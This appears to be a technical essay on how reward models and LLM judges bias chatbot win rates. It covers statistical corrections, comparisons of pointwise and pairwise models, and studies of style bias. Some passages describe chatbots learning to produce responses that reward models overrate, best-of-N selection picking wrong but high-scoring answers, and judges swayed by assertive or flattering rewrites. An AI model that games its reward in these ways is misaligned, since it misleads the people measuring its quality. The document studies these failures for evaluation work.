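Errors pull the reported win rate towards $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 50% when the two accuracies, $q_0$ and $q_1$, are equal. In the table's last column it is 58%, so the reported win rate is too high for any version that people prefer less than 58% of the time.

Real judges can be much more lopsided. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Users preferred Claude Opus 4 to Qwen3-235B in 45.1% of votes. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, agreed with 70% of the votes for Claude but only 44% of the votes for Qwen. At those rates, it would report a win rate of about 62% for Claude and be right about 56% of the time. The rates are rough because they come from about 50 votes, but the bias was clearly large,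 since the uncorrected 90% confidence interval contained the human win rate in 0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A judge's bias can also vary greatly between match-ups. When the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same judge's accuracies were 69% and 74%, which is close to symmetric.

### Why errors are rarely symmetric

The formula can be wrong just because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose a reward model is 85% accurate on an easy half of the pairs and 55% accurate on a hard half, for 70% overall. If people prefer the new version on 60% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones, the reward model reports a win rate of 53.5%. If those two preference rates are swapped, it reports 50.5%. The human win rate is 55% in both cases. Two consecutive versions of a chatbot may also produce more similar responses than the pairs in an accuracy test, in which case the test overestimates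 $a$.

Annotators also disagree with each other. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators prefer the new version on every prompt, so a flawless reward model reports a 100% win rate. It agrees with only 55% of individual labels, and all its disagreements favour the new version. A win rate above the model's accuracy therefore shows that some of its disagreements with annotators favour the new version, but this may be because of how the developer counts wins.

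The most worrying cause is training, since a chatbot can learn to give responses that the reward model scores too highly. If the new version has had more of this training than the old one, the errors will tend to favour it. Choosing among responses by their reward-model scores has a similar effect, even without training. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model picked the highest-scoring of $N$ answers to maths problems. As $N$ grew, the scores of the picked answers kept rising, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell.

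### Close calls and ties

Counting prompts won exaggerates a small bias in the reward model. Suppose the true score gaps between the two versions' responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so people prefer each version half the time. The reward model scores every response from the new version 0.1 too high because it over-rewards the formatting. For an evenly matched pair, this error raises the predicted probability that people prefer the new version's response only from 50% to 52.5%. But it changes the winner on many close prompts, so the new version's share of prompts won rises from 50% to 58%. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead gives 52%.

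The average predicted probability is reliable only if the individual probabilities are accurate. If an overconfident reward model tripled every gap, the count would stay at 58% but the average would rise to about 55%. It makes sense to check the predicted probabilities against human choices before relying on them, and to report both the count and the average. A large difference between the two may mean that small gaps are deciding the result.

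A reward model that judges every decided pair correctly can still bias the win rate through the way it splits ties. In the earlier example, human judges gave the new version 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties. A pointwise model has to pick a winner on the 30 tied pairs. If it gets all the decided pairs right and splits the tied ones evenly, it reports a win rate of 55%, the same as counting each tie as half a win. If it instead favors the new version on 20 of the 30 ties, it reports 60%. In both cases, the model would get a perfect score on an accuracy test that leaves out ties.

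### Sampling error

All the figures so far assume an unlimited number of prompts. With $N$ independent prompts, a win rate has an approximate 95% confidence interval of

$$W \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{N}}$$

A win rate of 55% on 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of 3.1 points, or a range of about 52% to 58%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The difference between two such win rates, one on user traffic and one on internal traffic, has a margin of about 4.4 points. The 27-point split at Meta is far too large to be sampling error on any reasonable number of prompts.

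The formula understates the margin of error when many prompts come from the same conversations. If 1,000 prompts come from 200 conversations, five from each, and results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1.8 times as large and the margin grows from 3.1 points to 4.1. Resampling whole conversations many times and recalculating the win rate each time gives a more accurate interval.

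Adding prompts doesn't remove a reward model's bias. In the top row of the table above, people prefer the new version 40% of the time, but the reward model's win rate is 51%. With 1,000 prompts, the confidence interval includes 50%, and a careful developer would call the result inconclusive. With 100,000, it runs from 50.7% to 51.3%, and the developer would confidently choose the wrong version. The interval only estimates the win rate that the same reward model would give on more prompts of the same kind, so it can exclude the rate at which people prefer the new version.

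### Correcting the reading with human labels

A developer can correct the bias by having people judge a small random sample of the pairs. Prediction-powered inference, for example, measures the reward model's average error on the labelled pairs and subtracts it from the win rate the model gives on the rest.

Suppose a reward model judges 10,000 pairs and reports a win rate of 57%. People and the reward model both judge another 500. On those 500, people prefer the new version 270 times (54%), the reward model prefers it 280 times (56%), and the two disagree on 150 pairs. The reward model was two points too generous on the labelled pairs, so the corrected win rate is

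$$57\% - (56\% - 54\%) = 55\%$$

Chen and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of 4.9 points. The 500 human labels alone give an estimate of 54% with a margin of 4.4 points. Adding 10,000 machine judgements makes the estimate less precise because the correction adds noise from those disagreements.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the machine judgements less weight:

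$$\hat w = \text{human win rate on the sample} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{large}} - W_{\text{small}})$$

Here $W_{\text{large}}$ and $W_{\text{small}}$ are the reward model's win rates on the 10,000 and the 500 pairs. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the reward model out. The best value depends mainly on how closely the reward model's choices track people's. In this example it is about 0.38, which gives $54\% + 0.38 \times 1\% = 54.4\%$ with a margin of 4.0 points. Reaching that precision with people alone would take about 587 labels, so the 10,000 machine judgements save about 87 human labels, or 15%.

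This modest saving is typical of a judge with 70% accuracy. With unlimited machine judgements, the share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the machine's choices and people's. When errors are symmetric and the contest is close, that is about $(2a-1)^2$ for a judge with accuracy $a$, or 16% at 70% accuracy and 36% at 80%. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, found similar savings, of up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf judge and up to 24.8% with one they had fine-tuned. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, argue that an LLM judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed when the models under test are at the frontier. So correction mostly removes bias, and a large machine-judged sample remains much less informative than a large human one.

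Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It solves the general formula for $w$:

$$\hat w = \frac{W + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the reward model reports a 52% win rate and both its accuracies are 70%, the correction gives 55%. But the correction involves dividing by a small number, 0.4 in this case, which magnifies any error in the inputs. Using a tenth of the Chatbot Arena votes as the labelled sample, Chen and colleagues got 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide with this correction, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena and found that the correction would be noisier than the human labels alone for all seven. With symmetric errors, it is less noisy than the human labels alone only when accuracy is above about 85%.

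Rogan–Gladen can remain accurate when the human win rate changes. Suppose a reward model has symmetric errors and is 70% accurate on all traffic, and the developer collects human labels only on internal traffic, where people prefer the two versions equally often. The reward model's win rate there is also 50%, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction. On user traffic, people prefer the new version 65% of the time, but the reward model's win rate is 56%, and prediction-powered inference leaves it at 56%. Rogan–Gladen corrects it to 65%.

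This correction works only if the two accuracies are the same on internal and user traffic. Suppose both are 70% on internal traffic, but 75% and 65% on user traffic, as in the table above. If people prefer the new version 55% of the time, the reward model reports a win rate of 57%. Correcting this with the internal accuracies gives 67.5%, which increases the error from 2 points to 12.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading such a correction can be. In one of the paper's tests, on biology exam questions, the LLM judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Using the same error rates for both models gave a negative estimate of the difference between them, with high confidence, when the true difference was positive.

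Lee and colleagues' assumption that error rates are stable also looks doubtful, given how much GPT-4o-mini's accuracy varied with the opponent. It is safer to collect new labels for each pair of versions, on the same traffic as the win rate. The developer also has to choose the pairs at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most corrections assume the choice of pairs doesn't depend on preferences already observed. A developer who keeps sending annotators the comparisons that still look close therefore needs a method designed for adaptive selection.

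### Pairwise win-rate error

Theorists who study reward models need a measure of how wrong a model is, and many have used the squared error in its scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose one based on comparisons. Their subject is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a chatbot writes $N$ responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. For a score function $r$, let

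$$\phi_r(y,y') = \mathbf{1}[r(y)>r(y')] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[r(y)=r(y')]$$

which is 1 if $y$ wins, 0 if it loses and one half for a tie. If $\hat r$ is the reward model and $r^*$ the true reward, the pairwise win-rate error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[\,|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y') - \phi_{r^*}(y,y')|\,\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn from the same chatbot. A reversed result adds a full point to the error, and a tie under only one of the two score functions adds half a point.

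Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, with a mean squared error of 1.35. Another scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with a mean squared error of 0.027. The second model's error is about 50 times smaller, but it gets every comparison backwards, while the first gets them all right. Rescaling a model's scores changes its squared error but never changes which response wins. Sriraman and Block add that developers only ever observe comparisons, so it is unclear whether there is a "true" numerical score to measure squared error against.

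The same calculation works for a win rate if $y$ comes from the new version and $y'$ from the old. The measured win rate then differs by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ from the share of prompts the new version would win under the true reward. Without ties, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the share of pairs the reward model gets wrong. If the reward model gets 30% wrong, the guarantee is very weak, because a measured win rate of 57% could correspond to a true one anywhere from 27% to 87%. Since $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ ignores the direction of the errors, it limits the bias but is not enough to determine how large the bias is or which version it favours.

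Sriraman and Block prove that if $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is small, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ achieves the best win rate possible from a given number of samples. If $N$ is too large, best-of-$N$ can still select responses that the reward model overrates. $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ also covers only typical responses from one chatbot, whereas a win rate compares two, and after training, the new version may give responses that the old one almost never gave. A reward model could therefore be accurate on the old version's responses and still be wrong about many of the pairs that determine the win rate.

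## Accuracy tests against human labels

The simplest way to test a reward model is to give it pairs that people have already judged and count how often it picks the same winner. When pointwise and pairwise models are trained on the same comparisons, the pairwise model's accuracy is usually one to three percentage points higher. The choice of test pairs strongly affects how well accuracy predicts a reward model's performance in other uses.

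### Three annotators per pair

Nie and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of pointwise and pairwise reward models on Meta's chatbot data. They sampled pairs of responses from user traffic, and three annotators judged each pair independently. From these labels they built three training sets: one with only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, one with every label, including contradictory ones, and one with each pair included once, with a label picked at random from its three. They trained a pointwise and a pairwise model on each set, then tested all six models against unanimous labels and against single random labels.

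| Training labels | Pointwise, single labels | Pairwise, single labels | Pointwise, unanimous labels | Pairwise, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 59.1% | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 60.6% | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| Every label | 58.9% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 60.7% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The baselines had presumably already learned from other preference data, since a model with an untrained scoring layer would be right only about 50% of the time. On pairs where the labelers were unanimous, training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the pointwise model and 5 to 6 for the pairwise model. Measured against single labels, the gains were at most 1.2 points for the pointwise model and 2.4 for the pairwise model.

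Label noise explains much of this. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen label matches the majority only two-thirds of the time. If a model agrees with the majority on a share $m$ of the split pairs, its measured accuracy on them is

$$\tfrac23 m + \tfrac13(1-m) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac{m}{3}$$

The measured accuracy on split pairs can't exceed 67%, and a three-point improvement in $m$ raises it by only one point. If half the pairs are unanimous, a model that always sides with the majority would score 83% overall. If training raises a model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on the unanimous half and leaves it at 51% on the split half, its overall accuracy rises from 59% to 61%. With 2,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so this improvement could easily go unnoticed.

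Dilution doesn't fully explain the results, because two of the three pointwise models gained nothing against single labels. Even three annotators choosing at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so at least one point of the four-point gain on unanimous pairs should have remained. Either these models got worse on the split pairs or the test was too small to detect a one-point change. Nie and colleagues give neither the number of test pairs nor confidence intervals.

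That also makes it hard to know how seriously to take the pairwise model's lead. It's ahead in all six comparisons between trained models, by 1.5 to 2.0 points on unanimous pairs. But the three training runs share the same test pairs, so a sample that happened to favour the pairwise model would favour it in all three. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, it takes about 2,700 test pairs to distinguish a 1.7-point gap from chance.

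Even if the lead in accuracy is real, it would hardly change a win rate. If people prefer the new version in 55% of pairs and errors are symmetric, a reward model with 71% accuracy gives a win rate of 52.1%, and one with 73% accuracy gives 52.3%.

Noisy labels did much less harm in training than in testing. Models trained on one random label per pair were about as accurate on unanimous pairs as models trained only on unanimous pairs. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large training set, but in a test they hide real improvements. It therefore makes sense for a developer to buy one label for each training pair and several for each test pair.

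Nie and colleagues caution that this may apply only to subjective qualities such as engagement, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Consistent with this, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IRPM* that when they removed pairs on which annotators had expressed at most a slight preference, accuracy on tests of reasoning and subtle errors rose by 2.2 points, even though the training set was smaller.

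### Models that reason before judging

Meta's two models each output only a number. Many newer reward models are generative and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Both pointwise and pairwise models can do this.

Training a pointwise model to do it is awkward because human labels say which of two responses is better but not what score either deserves. Song and colleagues' model, IRPM, reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. For each labelled pair, it writes several critiques of each response (normally four). A critique of the chosen response then earns a reward of

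$$+1 \ \text{ if } \ s^{c}_i > \bar{s}^{\,r} + \delta, \qquad -1 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where $s^c_i$ is the score in that critique, $\bar{s}^{\,r}$ is the rejected response's average score, and $\delta$ is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. Critiques of the rejected response earn +1 for scoring low enough. Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley–Terry probability itself as the reward, but training collapsed. Widening the gap between scores kept raising the reward even when the order was already right, so the scores drifted to the extremes.

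A further comparison used the same 21,000 human-labelled pairs and the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 starting model for every design. The tests were RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge detects subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. An ordinary pointwise model that outputs only a number averaged 71.6%, while a generative pairwise model, which reasons about both responses together, averaged 77.7%. IRPM, a pointwise model that also reasons but reads only one response at a time, averaged 77.1%, closing nearly all of the six-point gap.

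The averages don't show that the pairwise model led on RM-Bench, 84.3% to 79.6%, while IRPM led on JudgeBench, 74.6% to 71.1%. Each JudgeBench figure has a margin of error of more than 4 points because the test is small, so IRPM's 3.5-point lead could be luck. RM-Bench is several times larger, which makes the pairwise model's lead there more convincing.

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of seeing both responses, because they tested the same trained model on single responses and on pairs. Their model, also called PaTaRM, writes criteria suited to the prompt and scores a response against them. They trained it only to score single responses, then gave it both responses in one prompt without further training. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.0% for the 8-billion-parameter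 model and from 87.2% to 89.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The smaller model improved by 7.3 points on reasoning but only 1.9 on ordinary chat, and it got slightly worse on safety. Comparing two solutions side by side probably makes it easier to find the step where they diverge, and casual conversations often have no such step.

| Same training data | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pairwise lead |
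|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 70B, unanimous pairs | 70.6–71.0% | 72.1–72.9% | 1.5–2.0 |
| Jian and colleagues, 8B, RewardBench | 84.3% | 87.0% | 2.7 |
| Jian and colleagues, 14B, RewardBench | 87.2% | 89.7% | 2.5 |
| Song and colleagues, 8B, equal training budget | 71.6–74.0% | 73.5–75.1% | 0.9–1.9 |
| Song and colleagues, 32B, both generative | 77.1% | 77.7% | 0.6 |
| Song and colleagues, 32B, pointwise model outputs only a number | 71.6% | 77.7% | 6.1 |

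So the pairwise advantage survives, but it is small when the two models differ only in what they read.

Ties may explain some of the remaining accuracy gap between pointwise and pairwise models. A model that scores responses on a 10-point scale often gives two responses the same score. IRPM tied on 8.2% of pairs overall and on 11.3% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, and Song and colleagues counted each tie as half right. When they ran the model eight times per response and averaged the scores, ties fell below 1% and mean accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. They list J1, a pairwise judge of the same size that Whitehouse and colleagues trained in 2025, at 81.8%. A developer using a generative pointwise model for win rates should average several scores, or at least report the ties.

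Reasoning makes reward models slower. Song and colleagues timed 32-billion-parameter reward models on the same hardware. Scoring took 133 seconds per step of chatbot training with an ordinary pointwise model, 210 with IRPM and 560 with a pairwise reasoning model called RM-R1. Most of the pairwise model's extra time goes to comparing many candidate responses with each other, which a win rate doesn't require.

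It's also unclear how much reasoning helps to predict ordinary preferences, because most of these benchmarks test whether a model can spot an error. Song and colleagues list a generative model from DeepSeek at 64.7% on pairs from Chatbot Arena and a DeepSeek model that outputs only a number at 68.3%, each trained on 237,000 examples. For a social chatbot like Meta's, the lead of 1.5 to 2 points on engagement labels is probably a better guide than the maths and code results.

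### Does accuracy predict what people think of the trained chatbot?

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how much people like a chatbot trained with it. They measured nine reward models on a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, trained a chatbot with each, and asked the public to vote on the resulting chatbots.

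The benchmark's main part contains 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 chatbots, with votes from Chatbot Arena users. For the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all of them. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on such pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine chatbots trained this way and three unmodified Llama models.

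The best of the nine models trained using reward models reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the model they all started from. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer it to the starting model in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the starting model. One of those four was trained using the largest reward model in the experiment, which had 340 billion parameters.

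Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, so a good average isn't enough. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones also predicted the scores, though less well, and maths was the most informative subject. RewardBench accuracy was negatively correlated with the scores.

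The correlation of 0.77 is very imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and even that is optimistic because Frick and colleagues picked the best of many combinations of metric and prompt category. Both sets of votes also came from the same website, whose users may prefer similar formatting. Adjusting the final scores for style slightly lowered their correlations with human-vote metrics but didn't change those with correctness metrics. All nine reward models scored responses one at a time, so the experiment didn't test how well the accuracy of pairwise models predicts the results of training.

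Frick and colleagues also used a measure closer to how developers use win rates. They had each reward model rank the 20 chatbots in the benchmark and compared its ranking with the users' ranking. The agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the chatbot the reward model later trained. They suggest that rankings are too coarse, because training depends on getting individual pairs right. Most of the nine reward models may also have ranked the chatbots so well that their scores differed little.

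Choosing a reward model for training is a different problem from choosing one to measure progress, for which accuracy on individual votes is an incomplete guide. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge with one prompt, agreed with 65.7% of individual votes, and its ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the users' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used with a different prompt, agreed with 65.3% of votes, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.85, probably because its errors favoured particular chatbots while Gemini's mostly cancelled out.

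These high correlations are encouraging for win rates because they show that a judge can rank chatbots well even if it is wrong on a third of individual votes. But the 20 chatbots came from many developers and varied widely in quality. Two consecutive versions of the same chatbot are usually much closer in quality, so a smaller bias in the judge can put them in the wrong order.

### What later comparisons add

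Later work supports the warning about RewardBench. Jian and colleagues trained ordinary pointwise models on the same data as PaTaRM. The ordinary models were 2 to 3 points more accurate on RewardBench but 8 to 9 points less accurate on RM-Bench, where they scored slightly below the untrained models they started from.

The researchers then used two chatbots to write responses, had each reward model choose the best of eight, and graded its choices on five measures. PaTaRM chose better in 18 of 20 comparisons. The difference was clearest with the weaker chatbot, on a test where GPT-4.1 compared the chosen responses with those of a fixed opponent. Randomly chosen responses won 14.2% of the time. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's choices won only 14.7% of the time, despite its 86.3% accuracy on RewardBench, while PaTaRM's won 20.0%.

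Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch when training chatbots. A pairwise reward model called RRM was more accurate than IRPM on all four benchmark measures they list for both. But the same 7-billion-parameter chatbot scored higher on a multiple-choice knowledge test when trained with IRPM than when trained with RRM. RRM may have lost some of its advantage when its comparisons were converted into scores for training.

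These experiments are stronger evidence against RewardBench than for human-vote accuracy, because they measured success with LLM judges, instruction-following tests and exam questions. Unlike Frick and colleagues, neither team asked people to vote on the trained chatbots.

### Choosing the best of many

A reward model can have high pairwise accuracy and still be bad at choosing the best response from a large set. Suppose it ranks 16 responses to one prompt and puts the worst one first, but orders the other 15 correctly. It gets only 15 of the 120 possible pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 87.5%, but a developer who uses it to select the best of the 16 responses will get the worst one.

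Best-of-$N$ tests can detect this, because an independent check grades the response that the reward model picks. Frick and colleagues included such a test in their benchmark, with 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts in maths, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. If $g(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the reward model's result for a random set $S_K$ of $K$ responses is

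$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{y \in S_K} r_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

They calculated this for every $K$ from 1 to 32. A good reward model's curve keeps rising, while a curve that rises and then falls is a sign of over-optimisation, where the reward model increasingly picks wrong responses that it scores too highly. Many of the reward models over-optimised on the coding problems.

All the responses to a prompt come from the same chatbot, which makes the test harder than most benchmarks of hand-picked pairs. Frick and colleagues also drew pairs from these sets of responses, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The best reward model picked the correct one 69% of the time on average, and several scored around 60%. On coding, two of the nine models did worse than chance.

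In this experiment, best-of-$N$ results predicted the public's votes less well than pairwise accuracy did. Frick and colleagues point out that direct preference optimisation used a fixed set of responses, so the chatbots had little opportunity to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They expect best-of-$N$ measures to matter more in reinforcement learning, where the responses change during training. Best-of-$N$ tests also need an independent grader. A program can check arithmetic, but a test of engagement would need people to compare the chosen responses.

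### Pairs fixed in advance

In all these accuracy tests, no chatbot had been trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, but developers usually calculate win rates for chatbots with this training. Best-of-$N$ tests only partly address this difference, because the 32 candidates they search for overrated responses were written before any such training. Accuracy can also fall over time, as it did at Meta when reward models judged data collected after their training.

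Frick and colleagues' experiment included nine chatbots, each trained on the responses that its reward model had scored highest. Each chatbot would therefore probably have won against the original chatbot when judged by its own reward model. But the public saw no improvement in four of the nine, which suggests how misleading a win rate could be.

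## Controlled experiments on bias and over-optimisation

An accuracy test counts a judge's mistakes but doesn't show what causes them. To find the causes, researchers change the style of a response while keeping its content, or train a chatbot against a reward model and check the result with a second judge.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether LLM judges are easier to sway when they compare two responses than when they score each one alone. The judges were two small and two large open models from the Llama and Qwen families. In pairwise mode, a judge chose response A, response B or a tie for every pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the results. In pointwise mode, it scored each response from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the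 judge gave each one.

One experiment used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions on subjects such as writing, maths and reasoning, with responses from six older chatbots. The researchers recorded which of two responses a judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change facts or correct errors. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten response.

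| Judge | Assertive: pointwise / pairwise | Wordy: pointwise / pairwise | Flattering: pointwise / pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.5% / 33.3% | 8.0% / 31.0% | 10.5% / 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.0% / 42.5% | 12.0% / 39.0% | 7.5% / 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 11.0% / 41.0% | 9.0% / 35.5% | 10.5% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 8.5% / 25.5% | 8.0% / 35.2% | 10.2% / 36.0% |

On average, pairwise verdicts flipped about 35% of the time and pointwise verdicts about 9%. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to sway.

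Some of these flips may not be mistakes, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a reader might reasonably prefer a more confident or more courteous answer with the same facts. The design also has no neutral rewrite for comparison, and o3-mini may write better than a chatbot like Alpaca-13B. But both problems affect pointwise and pairwise judging, so they don't explain the gap between 9% and 35%.

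The other experiment avoids these problems by using 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. One prompt asks how to pay taxes and requires an answer of exactly three paragraphs, with bullet points in one of them and the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion". The researchers told the judges to assess only whether a response followed the rules. If both responses followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie.

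| | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen2.5, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties in pairwise mode | 2.4% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Ties in pointwise mode | 84.6% | 86.5% | 93.2% | 88.0% |

The pairwise judges almost always picked a winner, even though their prompt offered them a tie.

A developer could exploit this bias by making a chatbot's responses more assertive. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by the judges' verdicts, then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive. Those chatbots rose sharply under pairwise judging, while the ranking changed less under pointwise judging.

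### Robustness or coarse scores

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that pointwise scoring is more robust. Another explanation is that a seven-point scale is too coarse to register small differences of any kind.

Suppose a judge's underlying ratings are 5.8 for the better of two responses and 5.6 for the worse one, and rewriting the worse one in an assertive tone adds 0.3. The worse response is then rated 5.9 and wins a pairwise comparison. If pointwise scores are rounded to whole numbers, both responses score 6 before and after the rewrite, so they tie both times. The judge has the same bias in both modes, but rounding hides its effect on the pointwise scores. Rounding would also hide a real improvement of 0.3.

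One of the paper's tests is evidence against this explanation. The researchers wrote responses that broke one, two or all three formatting rules and had the two large judges compare them with a response that broke none. When a response that broke one or two rules sounded more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, but pointwise accuracy hardly changed. If the scale were too coarse to show any difference, the pointwise judges would have missed the broken rules too. However, breaking one of three rules is a large, obvious fault, and consecutive versions of a social chatbot seldom differ so clearly.

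The benefit of pointwise ties also depends on how a developer counts them. Suppose both kinds of judge favour the assertive version in 80% of the pairs they decide, but the pointwise judge decides only 10% of pairs and the pairwise judge 95%. If each tie counts as half a win, the assertive version's win rate is 53% with the pointwise judge and about 79% with the pairwise one. If the developer drops ties, the win rate is 80% with both judges.

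A trained pointwise reward model lacks this protection because its scores almost never tie. Even a 0.01 bonus for an assertive tone would decide every pair that is otherwise equal. So the 9% flip rate doesn't carry over to a model like Meta's pointwise one. The 35% doesn't carry over to Meta's pairwise model either, since that model learned from annotators' comparisons instead of following a prompt.

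### Verdicts that change on their own

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often an LLM judge changes its verdict when the responses stay the same. For each of 29 prompts, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same two responses 50 times, in random order, and scored each response 50 times on a 10-point scale.

On average, 13.6% of pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that prompt. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 prompts, and the highest rate was 56%. (A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome.) The two responses' mean scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can turn a weak or non-existent difference into an apparent winner.

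The scores support the verdicts somewhat better than this suggests. A single score varied by about 0.6 points from run to run, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12, and a gap of 0.36 is three times that. The significance test found no difference, but it pooled all 29 prompts, so it would also find none if each response were clearly better on half of them. The scores also had little room to differ, because the two responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

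Pointwise scoring is no steadier if a developer scores each response only once. With a true gap of 0.36 and that much noise, single scores would put the two responses in the wrong order about a third of the time, assuming the scale is fine enough to prevent ties.

Removing the deliberate randomness from the judges' output cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A trained reward model that outputs a number has neither problem, since it takes no judging prompt and gives essentially the same score every time. But it also repeats its mistakes, so running it again won't reveal them.

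### What trained reward models favour

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested trained reward models and LLM judges, and asked people about the same pairs of responses. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each pair, a language model rewrote a response to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The judges compared the two rewrites, so any general polish from rewriting affected both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

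The automatic judges disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs across all five features. The four reward models, all trained on the same public dataset, did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The automatic judges preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs, so a developer who wants to predict people's choices has little bias to correct here.

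Agreement with the user shows a different pattern. People and reward models each preferred the more agreeable response about half the time, while LLM judges preferred it 75–85% of the time. The reward models still disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, because they favoured the more agreeable response in different cases. These errors mostly cancel out in a win rate, but the LLM judges' errors would raise the win rate of whichever chatbot version agrees with users more.

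Bharadwaj and colleagues trace some of the biases to the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models amplify such small imbalances. But a pointwise model can seem to amplify an imbalance even when it has learned it exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 54.4% corresponds to a score bonus of about 0.18 for jargon. If a reward model has exactly that bonus and the developer counts prompts won instead of averaging the predicted probabilities, the response with jargon wins every pair whose scores would otherwise be equal.

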